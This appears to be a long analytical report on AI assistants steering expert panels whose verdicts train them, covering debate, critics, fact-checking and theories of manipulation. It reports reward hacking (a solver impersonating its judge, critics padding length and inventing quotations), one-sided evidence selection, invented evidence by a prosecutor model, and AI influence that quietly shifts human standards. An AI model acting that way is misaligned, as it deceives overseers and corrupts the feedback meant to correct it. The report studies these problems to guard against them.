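A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so each group needs about 390 verdicts. With five specialists per verdict, the two groups together require about 3,900 individual judgements. If developers repeat the test in every cycle, as Dietz's argument implies they should, eight rounds take more than 31,000 judgements. The number of verdicts needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% takes about 1,565 per group, whereas about 30 per group would be enough to detect the effect of the slanted help that cut "wait" from 68% to 32%.

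Taking verdicts before and after help on the same case requires fewer cases. If help moves 15% of verdicts from "wait" to "treat" and 5% the other way, about 155 cases are enough. But specialists may change their minds just because they think again, or stick to an answer because they have already written it down. A fairer design records everyone's first verdict, then randomly gives some panels help and others only extra time. Some specialists should also never use the assistant, since working with it could change even their first judgements, as it did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces.

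Random assignment shows that the assistant's help changed the panel's verdicts, but not whether it made them more accurate. To find out, developers could add cases with known answers and count how many verdicts changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, as the dermatology study of CORA did. But the assistant may behave differently on questions that have no known answer.

A more intrusive test would try to expose the specialists' own biases. Biechy and colleagues, who showed that choices alone can't reveal a fixed bias, also modeled an observer who intervenes in a series of repeated choices by secretly making one option fail every time. An unbiased person soon gives that option up, but someone with a strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. They proved that, with enough forced failures, the observer can tell the two apart as reliably as they like. In their simulations, 16 failures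 in a row were usually enough.

The proof doesn't cover every bias. Consider a person who always recognises a failure but overlooks some successes, whatever they expected to see. This person behaves like an unbiased person whose options succeed less often, and both see forced failures the same way, so the test can't detect the bias. Biechy and colleagues ran the test only in simulations. They note that 16 forced failures would be far too disruptive for real users, that nobody should fabricate outcomes, and that identifying a bias doesn't correct it.

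Randomised help avoids some of these problems because it tests only whether the assistant changes the verdicts. It requires no false information and no theory of how specialists go wrong. Any bias of theirs that the assistant doesn't affect appears in both groups and cancels out of the comparison, so the test can't detect it.

The table sets out which connection each design removes and what remains.

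| Design | What it cuts or measures | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight evaluation | Cuts the path from a proposal's consequences to its judges | Persuasion before the vote, and deference to people in the predicted future | Judges must understand predictions without having seen the results |
| Decoupled approval | Cuts the link between an action and the feedback on that same action | Help that favours one answer over another, and leakage | Judges must assess actions that nobody took |
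| Judges from another future | Cuts the link between influencing people and receiving their approval | Influence common to all futures, and errors along the chain | Requires honest answers from the AI and predictions about futures that won't happen |
| Frozen earlier version | Cuts the arrow from trained model to assistant | Inherited tastes and blind spots | The assistant falls behind the model it helps to judge |
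| Another developer's model | Cuts the same arrow, usually with a more distant relative | Shared training data and similar errors | The assistant may know less about the trained model's reasons |
| Assistant rewarded without the verdict | Cuts the arrow from verdict to reward, for the help only | Leakage, and spillover from rewarded answers if the models share weights | Needs another measure of good help |
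| Training on unassisted verdicts | Cuts the arrow from assistant to panel | Experts' own errors, and lasting effects of earlier help | Loses the benefit of good help |
| Randomly assigned help | Cuts nothing, but measures the arrow from assistant to panel | Whether the panel moved towards the truth | About 780 verdicts to detect a 10-point shift |

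## Do opposed or restricted assistants break the loop?

A panel that excludes the assistant loses its good advice, so some designs keep it in the deliberation but limit its influence. Developers can give it an opponent, accept its claims only after the specialists have checked them, or let it supply evidence but not a conclusion.

### The incentive in a debate

Suppose two copies of a model debate the patient's case, one arguing for "treat" and the other for "wait", and each earns a reward equal to the share of specialists who side with it. If one copy earns r, the other earns 1 − r, so each can gain only what the other loses. Game theorists treat this as a zero-sum game.

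If an assistant advises alone and earns reward when the panel agrees with it, it earns more by swaying more panels. Two opposed debaters can't both win over the same panel, but each still gains from steering it, and their efforts cancel only if they steer equally well. Suppose a specialist's odds of choosing "wait" over "treat" start at 1.5, and each debater's rhetoric doubles the odds of its own answer. The odds of "wait" stay at 1.5. If the rhetoric for "treat" quadruples its odds instead, perhaps because the case for acting is more vivid, the odds of "wait" fall to 0.75 and its probability falls from 60% to 43%.

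Supporters of debate expect the side arguing for the truth to have an advantage. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed the method in 2018, argued that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. In the example of the six trials, the debater for "treat" might describe all three trials in its favour and only one of the three for "wait", which lowers the odds of "wait" to 0.375. The opponent only has to name the two missing trials, each of which doubles the odds of "wait", to bring them back to 1.5.

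*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a software example. One debater writes a large program, and the other, the critic, claims that one of its functions returns the wrong value. The programmer traces the function step by step, the critic disputes a single call to a software library, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system uses a different version of the library. A human judge can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the program.

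The advantage disappears if the opponent can't see the flaw. Two copies of one model share its blind spots, so if the model misreads the fourth trial, neither side will correct the other. The specialists may even trust the misreading more because both sides accept it. A debater from an unrelated developer would probably still share some of these errors, but fewer. A false argument can also be too long to refute, and much of the theory addresses this problem.

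### What debates do to human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one arguing for a true statement about the topic and the other for a false one, participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, which argued for the false statement half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

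The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but each condition had about 100 people, so the gap between the two final scores could be due to chance. An adviser that is wrong half the time is also a weak comparison, because developers would be unlikely to choose such an assistant.

Carro and colleagues also tried several ways of combining judges. When they took the majority of separate votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. In another condition, small groups discussed the question after the debate, and their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The five specialists might therefore lose little by voting without talking to one another, and separate votes would keep one persuaded member from winning over the rest.

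Rhetoric can still move verdicts in a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that techniques such as jargon and extra length shifted 369 judges' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers kept only debates in which the technique also swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

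### Debate as a source of rewards

Debate becomes part of the training loop when judges' verdicts are used as rewards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested how accurate such rewards would be, with language models as the only judges and no human participants.

A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting as critic, then said whether it agreed with the solution, and both sides argued their case to a weaker model, which judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, which researchers call *consultancy*, only the solution's author argued. The experiment used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, all with solutions that a program could check.

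The researchers measured the judges by *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for identifying right solutions and for identifying wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had worked through the solutions for themselves.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Correct verdicts in which the judge checked the solution |
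|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points, not significant | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points, not significant | 67% → 53% |

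Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A simpler prompt also cut the first gain in the table to 7.3 points.

Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often. This helps training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

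In the successful pairings, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's, so the judge was largely adopting the critic's assessment. If the critic is the model in training, the reward mostly reflects that model's assessment of its own answer. The model may still learn something, because models check solutions better than they write them. The debaters in this study solved 60% to 74% of the problems but judged solutions correctly 76% to 91% of the time. But the debate would still miss most of the mistakes that the model misses when it checks its own work.

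Elasky and colleagues didn't train a model on these verdicts, but Google DeepMind researchers ran a similar debate during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one Gemini model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions. A weaker, fixed model judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

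Without a critic, the solver's reward rose while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones well for much longer, and the solver kept its accuracy. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

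The critic also learned to exploit the judge. With no length limit, it won almost every exchange by writing more, so the researchers capped critiques at 150 words or fewer. They expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrain them. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because attacking them earned it more reward. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts in that case, so rebuttals may matter more in training than they did for Elasky and colleagues.

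An opponent can therefore restrain a model even when both are the same model in different roles. But the judge can usually verify a flaw in a mathematical solution. When the specialists disagree about how much a few extra months of life are worth, neither debater may be able to point to an error.

### What the proofs assume about the judge

Theorists ask which questions a limited judge could settle if both debaters argued as well as possible. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) restates the original result that a judge limited to fairly quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The paper adds that the judge needs to inspect very little of the debate.

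Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one can exploit them by splitting an easy question into hard pieces. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose an argument for "treat" has 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. An opponent who must challenge one step will pick the false one only 1% of the time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the opponent an easier job. One debater, the *prover*, splits the claim into steps. Its opponent, the *estimator*, only has to say how probable each step is. The prover must then choose a step and argue that the estimate is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator could give every step a 99% chance of being true, which leaves the whole argument with only a 37% chance of holding if the steps are independent. The prover loses because it doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it can't show that any particular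 estimate is wrong.

They prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. An honest prover can also win if it finds a *stable* argument, one that small changes in the probabilities of its steps would not overturn. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability because the earlier one had led to an error in the main theorem. A true argument with 100 indispensable steps isn't stable, so the protocol would reject it along with the false ones. The specialists would be more likely to accept a case that rests on several trials with similar results, since some doubt about any one of them would not overturn it.

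These proofs model the human judge as an *oracle*, a fixed function O(u) that returns yes or no to any question u. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the same model. The debaters reduce a hard question to ones the oracle can answer. Its answers are correct by definition and don't depend on what it has just read. If an assistant persuades the specialists that a three-month gain in survival is enough to justify treatment, they become a different oracle. The theorem holds equally for the new oracle, so it doesn't protect against changes to the judge's standards.

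In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ask whether debaters who don't know the judge's standards can learn the right answers from verdicts alone. They assume that the standards are fixed and that the right answer always has a defence no reply can defeat. Even under these assumptions, opposition can hinder learning. In one of their examples, opposed debaters can give the wrong answer in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

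Part of the difficulty is deciding what makes a good critic. A perfect opponent would beat any critic, so if developers judge critics by their worst result, all critics look equally good, including one that never tries to win. In another example, such a critic lets wrong answers through, and on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong. If developers instead penalise the critic only for losing debates it could have won, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however long training lasts.

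Wrong verdicts can do more harm in this setting than wrong labels do in ordinary learning. Let d be the number of mistakes that even the best learner may make with a perfect judge, and k the number of wrong verdicts. Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which any learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In the ordinary setting, a learner can keep the total to k plus a term that grows more slowly. An assistant that steers the specialists in a few cases could therefore cause the trained model to err in many others.

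### Counting only passed checks

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a protocol with one assistant and no opponent, in which the person judging may also make mistakes. The person accepts a claim only after it has passed enough checks and rejects it as soon as one fails. Explanations may help the person decide what to check, but they don't count as evidence.

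Suppose the assistant has summarised the records of 400 earlier patients in a table, and the specialists want to avoid accepting a table with 20% or more of its entries wrong. In each round, a specialist picks an entry at random, asks the assistant for the matching record and compares it with the hospital's original. If the table is that bad, a correctly performed check passes with a probability q of at most 0.8. Suppose specialists perform each check correctly with a probability c of at least 0.99. The chance that the bad table passes is then at most

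1 − c(1 − q) = 1 − 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.802.

An evidence score starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/0.802, or about 1.25. The specialists accept the table only once the score reaches 20 (1/0.05), which keeps the chance of accepting a bad table below 5%. That takes 14 passes in a row, since 0.802^14 is about 0.046. Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of limit holds however the assistant adapts its answers. If every entry is right and the assistant always finds the correct record, the chance that the specialists accept the table is at least 0.99^14, or about 87%.

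A table with only a few errors could easily pass. To get the same protection against a single wrong entry, the specialists would need more than 1,200 passes, so reading all 400 entries would be quicker. Additional checks also give a correct table more chances to fail because of a specialist's mistake.

The specialists may want to follow up entries that look odd instead of always checking at random. They can do this if they choose at random, before each round, whether to make a random check or ask a question of their own. If the two are equally likely, they need 29 passes to reach the original guarantee, even if their own questions never catch anything.

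This guarantee requires the specialists' error rate to stay within a limit whatever the assistant says. Specialists who over-rely on the assistant might exceed that limit, because it could talk them into overlooking a mismatch. Zhang and colleagues tested a related procedure only with language models in both roles, so their simulations don't show how often people would make such errors.

The protocol also requires claims that are definitely true or false. The specialists could use it to check how many patients died in a trial or whether a summary left out any trials on an agreed list. Passing these checks won't settle whether to treat or wait if the answer depends on how the specialists weigh survival against side effects.

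### Evidence without a conclusion

An assistant can also help with the facts without giving its opinion. Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users, which careful human raters had already labelled as accurate or inaccurate. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a rating. It did this 50 times for each sentence, took the most common rating as its answer, and used the share of valid attempts that agreed with that answer as its confidence.

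The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Online raters working alone judged 75.1% correctly, and their majority verdicts were correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majorities were more accurate than the AI, at 71.3% compared with 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's ratings for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

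The researchers then tried nine kinds of help on the low-confidence sentences, with a separate group of raters for each, plus an unassisted group. The table shows individual raters' accuracy for the kinds that differ most.

| What raters saw | When the AI's rating was right | When the AI's rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
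| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0%, no clear change |
| The AI's rating alone | Better | No clear change |
| Its rating and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Its evidence, reasoning and rating | 86% | Worse |
| All of these and its confidence | 84% | Worse |
| Two opposing cases, each with evidence, reasoning and a rating | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the quotations clearly raised accuracy across all 280 sentences. Raters who saw just the AI's rating did better than unassisted raters when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, although the drop could be due to chance. The two opposing cases amounted to a one-turn debate. Unlike the choice of three candidate answers in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, they did not lead to over-reliance, but they also brought no benefit. Raters may have ignored both sides.

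Jain and colleagues repeated the test of quotations with more raters per sentence. Majority verdicts on the 280 sentences were 84.5% accurate, which raised combined accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, since the 89.3% figure came from the first round and people from the earlier rounds could take part again.

By the third round, unassisted individuals from the same pool had improved with practice, scoring 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer improved accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, and raters who saw the AI's full reasoning, rating and confidence did worse than those without help. Human verdicts were still useful, because combining unassisted majorities with the AI's confident ratings gave 90.3% accuracy. Developers training on assisted verdicts would have to keep testing whether the help still improves accuracy.

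Dividing the work by confidence leaves part of the loop in place. If the fact-checker were the model in training, its own ratings would be the labels for the 1,638 sentences that people didn't judge. The published percentages imply that it misjudged 236 sentences, including about 125 that it rated confidently. Training would reinforce the confident mistakes, which no rater would see.

Evidence-only help also lets the assistant choose the evidence. Jain and colleagues did not reward their fact-checker for changing raters' minds, but an assistant rewarded when the panel agreed with it could learn to quote only the trials that favour "treat".

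### Critics and their rewards

A critic is restricted in another way, since it points out flaws in an answer instead of proposing one. OpenAI's critic models of 2022 and 2024 were early examples. Newer methods train a critic on the results of its critiques. *Critique-RL* (2025) pairs the critic with a second model that revises its own answer in response to the critique, and needs no critiques from a stronger supervisor. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses a critique to train a stronger model only if the critique is relevant and useful and the revised answer is correct.

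*ReCrit* (2026) scores critiques by comparing the answers before and after each one. A critique earns 1 point if a wrong answer becomes right and 0.6 if a right answer stays right. It loses 1 point if a right answer becomes wrong and 0.1 if a wrong answer stays wrong. As long as developers know which answers are right, the critic can't raise its score by persuading a panel.

Nobody knows the right answers to the specialists' questions, so developers might count an answer as right if it matches the panel's verdict. That would put the critic back in the loop. Suppose the model first answers "wait", and the panel would agree. A critic that leaves this answer alone earns 0.6. If it persuades both the model and the panel to switch to "treat", the first answer counts as wrong and the revised one as right, so the critic earns 1, even if "wait" was actually right.

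## Can good help be told apart from steering?

Assistants are supposed to change verdicts, so influence alone is not a fault. An assistant that left every verdict as it was would be harmless but useless. A critic that persuades the panel to switch to "treat" deserves its reward if "treat" is right and its objection was sound. CORA influenced both the dermatology physicians who gave up wrong answers and those who gave up right ones.

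Good help gives the panel better grounds for its verdict. If developers know the right answer, they can judge those grounds by the verdicts they lead to. If they don't, they might say that help moves the panel towards what it would conclude under good conditions, and that steering moves it away. Good conditions would presumably include enough time, all the relevant trials and a fair account of each side. But somebody has to decide which trials are relevant and what makes an account fair, so the test relies either on the specialists' judgement, which it was meant to check, or on the assistant, if they ask it to decide.

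### The ideal adviser

Philosophers faced the same difficulty in defining what is good for a person. In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what they would want their actual self to pursue if they were fully and vividly informed and made no errors in reasoning. This imagined self became known as an ideal adviser. Like a hypothetical verdict, it is meant to correct for ignorance and haste while keeping the standard the person's own.

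Connie Rosati raised two objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. First, people may not care about what their adviser wants. An adviser needs empathy to understand how a person's blunt remarks hurt friends, but a person without empathy may have no interest in the wishes of someone who has it. Second, the adviser may be impossible. The adviser would have to fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn obtuseness in order to compare them, and each requires a different kind of character. Anyone whose character could change enough to do this would have no settled personality on which to base a preference. David Sobel similarly argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that knowing about many other lives can prevent someone from knowing what it is like to live one life in ignorance of the rest.

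Norlin replies that Rosati never quite proves the adviser impossible, and that the objections apply only to accounts that require knowing everything. Rosati describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Developers could give a panel similar conditions, with rest, time and a complete file. The assistant could still influence the verdict by how it orders the file and what it emphasizes.

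Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, considers what could determine the right conditions for reflection and finds problems with every candidate:

- The facts alone might determine them, if the right condition is simply full information. But people may reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they learn things, and no fact settles a conflict between two things a person values.
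- A person's present views might determine them. But people are often torn about how to reflect, and their present views on the matter could be mistaken.
- The views a person would hold after ideal reflection might determine them. But this is circular, like choosing the best voting system by a vote held under the best voting system.

It also doesn't help much if people approve of a process after going through it. Somebody brainwashed into loving paperclips may sincerely say that the brainwashing showed them the truth. Similarly, a novel could contain no falsehoods but reliably turn its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this may regard the book as brainwashing, but would regard it as insight after reading it. Carlsmith concludes that people have to decide how much authority to give each process and can't leave such choices to an imagined better self. Developers who train on "what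 experts would conclude under good conditions" likewise have to choose the conditions and defend the choice, which they could do in several ways.

### Approving kinds of influence in advance

Christiano has suggested a whitelist. People would decide beforehand what they want to influence them, and the AI would protect them from the rest, so they wouldn't have to recognise manipulation themselves. Christiano expects these decisions to resemble the ones people already make about how to spend tomorrow, so people's reasoning wouldn't need to improve as fast as the AI's. A chain of delegates would extend the method over longer periods.

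The five specialists might allow original trial reports, statistical software and discussion with one another, and exclude any argument written for a particular member. An assistant could then no longer exploit what it had learnt about each specialist's doubts. But a whitelist covers kinds of influence, and a particular instance of an allowed kind may still be a problem. For example, a whitelist that allows summaries of trials also allows a summary that covers three trials supporting "treat" and only one supporting "wait". The specialists could require every summary to cover all the trials on an agreed register, and anyone could check that it did. Such a rule is much harder to write for emphasis, or for whether to measure success by survival or by quality of life.

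Christiano acknowledges a difficulty that the researcher Wei Dai has often raised. People's views develop largely through contact with other people, many of whom are competing for influence. A specialist may well want to hear from colleagues, but a colleague may bring arguments that an AI adviser prepared. A whitelist that includes colleagues lets those arguments through, while one that excludes them deprives the specialist of one of the best ways of finding mistakes. Christiano has mentioned some possible solutions, such as reflecting separately until one is wise enough to judge whom to trust, or agreeing early on not to use powerful AI advisers. Both demand a lot, and neither leaves much of the assisted panel.

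### Comparing many possible deliberations

Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips. Five years after watching it, a viewer decides that paperclips are great and spends their time making them. The viewer can look back over those five years of thinking and find nothing wrong. An AI system that aims at the viewer's eventual opinion therefore has no reason to warn about the advertisement.

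Their proposed defence is for the AI to go by the average opinion across all the possible worlds that looked equally good in advance, which doesn't require anyone to detect the manipulation. Before watching the advertisement, the viewer would have been equally happy to watch many others, and nearly all the possible versions of the viewer who watched one of those think that a future full of paperclips is bad. The defence assumes that subtle manipulation is rare unless somebody has selected an action very carefully.

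Averaging could work for a panel. Suppose there are 100 equally acceptable ways to brief the specialists on a case, and each has an independent 3% chance of leading to "treat". An assistant that could foresee the result of every briefing would find at least one that leads to "treat" in about 95% of cases (1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 0.95). If the target is instead the average over all 100 briefings, "treat" gets about 3%, however hard the assistant searches.

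Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample themselves. Suppose people can think properly only in air of a certain composition and pressure, and in any other air they very slowly go mad, without obvious symptoms. An AI that compared many possible atmospheres would find that people go mad in most of them. Normal air would look unusual, and averaging would favour the conclusions of the mad. Averaging doesn't distinguish an outcome that is rare because somebody engineered it from one that is rare because it depends on a condition that good reasoning needs.

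Their remedy is to presume in favour of the average unless an argument overrides it. One such argument is that a situation closely resembles the conditions to which humans are adapted. They don't allow the argument that a situation is what would have happened by default, because the default may already include other people's manipulation. The argument from adaptation seems reasonable for air, but it gives less guidance for a panel whose members have used AI tools throughout their careers, because the conditions familiar to them include the assistant.

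A rare good argument creates the same problem as unusual air. Suppose only three of the 100 briefings mention a decisive trial, and only those three lead to "treat". Averaging discards the three best-informed verdicts. A commenter asked Christiano why the method wouldn't filter out a friend's good arguments along with the bad ones. He accepted that it would filter out anything that significantly changed a person's values, unless the person specifically wanted that influence. The method would not help people who can't tell whether their friend is helping or manipulating them.

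Developers could show the rare argument to the other 97 panels, but if those panels changed their verdicts too, their agreement would add little evidence that the argument was good help, because a good enough advertisement might also persuade everyone who saw it. If the argument concerns a trial, the panels can tell good help from steering by looking the trial up.

The method would also miss steering that affects all 100 briefings, just as exchanging judges between futures would. Christiano didn't think it especially far-fetched that many manipulators might push a person in the same direction. The average also depends on how much weight each deliberation gets. If meeting a former patient would change the specialists' minds, the result depends on how many of the acceptable briefings include the meeting, which someone has to decide. Like the chain of delegates, the method also needs reliable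 answers about futures that won't happen. Christiano and colleagues think getting those answers may remain an open problem even if the AI answers every ordinary question honestly.

### Limiting the amount of change

The limit on influence from *Constructive Alignment* works as a budget and spares developers from judging each argument. The paper writes θ_t for a person's preferences at time t, π for the AI's policy and π₀ for a baseline policy. The influence at time t is the distance d between the average preferences that the two policies lead to:

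Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]).

A policy is acceptable only if it stays within two limits:

Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t.

Suppose that without an assistant, the specialists would keep requiring a gain of 12 months of life before choosing "treat". With the assistant, their threshold falls over four rounds to 11, 9, 6 and then 3 months. The gaps between the two thresholds are 1, 3, 6 and 9 months, which add up to 19. With B = 15 and δ_max = 5, the assistant breaks the second limit in the third round, when the gap reaches 6 months. That limit is meant to control the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap, so it allows a five-month gap whether the gap opened overnight or over a year.

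The budget would also stop an assistant that was right to lower the threshold. It may still be worthwhile if the worst steering would do much more harm than the best help would do good.

The formula can also miss influence altogether, because it compares averages. An assistant that is equally likely to push the threshold up to 18 months or down to 6 leaves the average at 12, so the assistant uses none of its budget. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, a target can be influenceable even when nobody can shift it on average. Developers could detect this influence by measuring the distance between the policies' full distributions of outcomes instead of between their averages.

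Whether help counts as steering then depends on the baseline it is compared with. For education, *Constructive Alignment* suggests that the right comparison may be a human tutor. If a panel's baseline were last year's assistant, the comparison would not penalize any steering that assistant had already done. The paper concedes that a baseline of no intervention works for limiting manipulation but is inadequate where people's existing preferences do harm, as with addiction or discrimination.

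A separate rule in the same framework forbids the AI from acting in ways that are expected to increase the factual error in any belief that shapes a person's preferences. The one-sided summary of the trials would break this rule. Applying the rule requires something independent to measure error against, such as the full list of six trials. The rule covers only factual error, so it doesn't apply to an argument that three months of life are enough.

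### Asking the panel afterwards

Developers could also tell the specialists how the assistant influenced them and ask whether they accept that influence. *Constructive Alignment* has a similar requirement that a person looking back should not strongly prefer another course that was readily available. Disclosure should work well for omissions, because specialists who learn that the summary left out two trials supporting "wait" can read those trials and reopen the case.

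Asking specialists whether they approve of how the assistant influenced them works less well when it has changed the standard by which they judge. If developers tell them that it persuaded them to require three months instead of 12, they may reply that it was right to do so. They would be using the three-month standard to approve of how they came to hold it, whereas a panel that still required 12 months might be appalled. Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), points out that a successfully brainwashed person will be happy about it in hindsight, so people should ideally judge the influence beforehand.

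The disclosure can also steer the specialists. "The assistant corrected an outdated threshold" and "the assistant wore down your objections" might describe the same conversation, and if the assistant writes the account, it can choose which description to use. Developers could give the specialists the complete record instead, but they may not have time to read it. Wu's experiment with swapped choices is another reason not to rely heavily on how people defend their verdicts.

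In a reply to Byrnes, Abram Demski suggests a way to ask in advance. It uses the *reflection principle* of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which says that people who trust their future judgement should already defer to it:

P_now(A, given that P_later(A) = x) = x.

Suppose a specialist gives "wait" a 60% chance of being right and learns that an hour with the assistant will lower their estimate to 27%. If they trust the assistant's influence, they should move to 27% immediately. If they refuse, they are treating the coming change as illegitimate, much as they would an opinion they expected to form while drunk. People avoid heroin for a similar reason, even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more.

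This lets the specialists on the panel express distrust before the assistant can change their standards. But they could distrust a good assistant or trust a bad one, and the principle doesn't determine which processes deserve trust. Demski expects the full answer to be as complex as human values.

### Is there a principled line at all?

Byrnes doubts that good help can be told apart from steering, because people don't have a finished set of long-term goals that an AI could either serve or subvert. They discover what they want through experience and conversation, and different conversations can lead them to want different things. Even a plain fact can change what someone is trying to do. So we can't measure an assistant's influence on people's goals against their real goals, which are partly undecided.

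On this account, the everyday idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and that person presses it, we trace the act back to Bob's will and stop there, because we think a will starts chains of causes but has no causes of its own. But every desire has causes, including the desires nobody objects to, and an AI that modelled people accurately would model those causes too. Whether we call an influence "counsel" or "manipulation" also depends partly on whether we like it. For example, people skilled at influencing others tend to call what they do inspiration or leadership.

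Byrnes worries that an AI with a goal of its own and a desire not to manipulate could gradually shift people's norms while classing each step as helpful advice. The argument concerns a hypothetical AI with motivations modelled on the human brain, and Byrnes declines to say whether it applies to language models. Still, the training loop raises the same concern. If the panel's verdicts define acceptable advice, then advice that gradually changes those verdicts also changes the standard meant to restrain it.

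One commenter on the post defined deception without mentioning free will. Under this definition, A deceives B when A says something false or incomplete that predictably gives B false beliefs, and B then acts on them in a way that serves A. This covers invented evidence and one-sided summaries, but not the harder case of an honest argument that changes what B values.

Others argued that the distinction between help and steering can be useful even if it is blurred. Many cases are clear, people can consent to influence as they do in therapy, and users could instruct an AI to report anything they might consider manipulative. However, some people who agree to coaching or therapy later feel manipulated by it, and an AI might find forms of influence that its users would never think to object to. Still, most of the bad behaviour in the experiments on persuasion and approval was not subtle. For example,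 the model that played a prosecutor invented evidence, and a rule against clear cases of manipulation would have caught that without having to settle the unclear ones.

John Wentworth offers a reason to think that a precise concept exists even though nobody has found it. A general problem-solver splits its goals into subgoals, and it would fail if the part working on one subgoal kept overwriting the others. He concludes that capable minds must have some way for their parts to cooperate without manipulating one another. Wentworth calls the argument frustratingly non-constructive, since it doesn't show what that way is. Byrnes answers that the human brain doesn't work through separate modules like this, and that people keep the larger goal in mind while working on a part of it.

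Byrnes considered an AI that is indifferent to what people end up wanting, but rejected it because nobody can explain a difficult new idea without caring whether the listener understands. The most useful reply for a panel came from a commenter, who suggested that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully and remain indifferent to their conclusion. Developers could reward an assistant when the specialists can answer questions about all six trials and state the best case for each option, whichever way they then vote. That would remove the reward for winning agreement. Somebody other than the assistant would have to write the questions, since the choice of what the panel must understand can favour one side. The assistant also wouldn't challenge a specialist who understood an argument perfectly but dismissed it out of prejudice.

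### Questions of fact and questions of value

Max Harms, replying to Byrnes, distinguished changing people's plans from changing their values. Telling someone that a shop is closed changes their plan to go there, while telling them intense stories about the suffering of pigs may change how much they care about pigs. An AI that avoided changing people's values, but not their plans, could still give them a great deal of information.

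"Treat or wait?" combines both kinds of question, and developers could ask them separately. The specialists require a gain of 12 months. If the assistant finds a new trial that raises the forecast gain from six months to 14, survival data can later show whether the forecast was right. If it instead persuades the specialists to accept a gain of three months, no survival data can show whether that is enough. Recording the forecast and the required gain before and after the assistant's help would show which one had changed.

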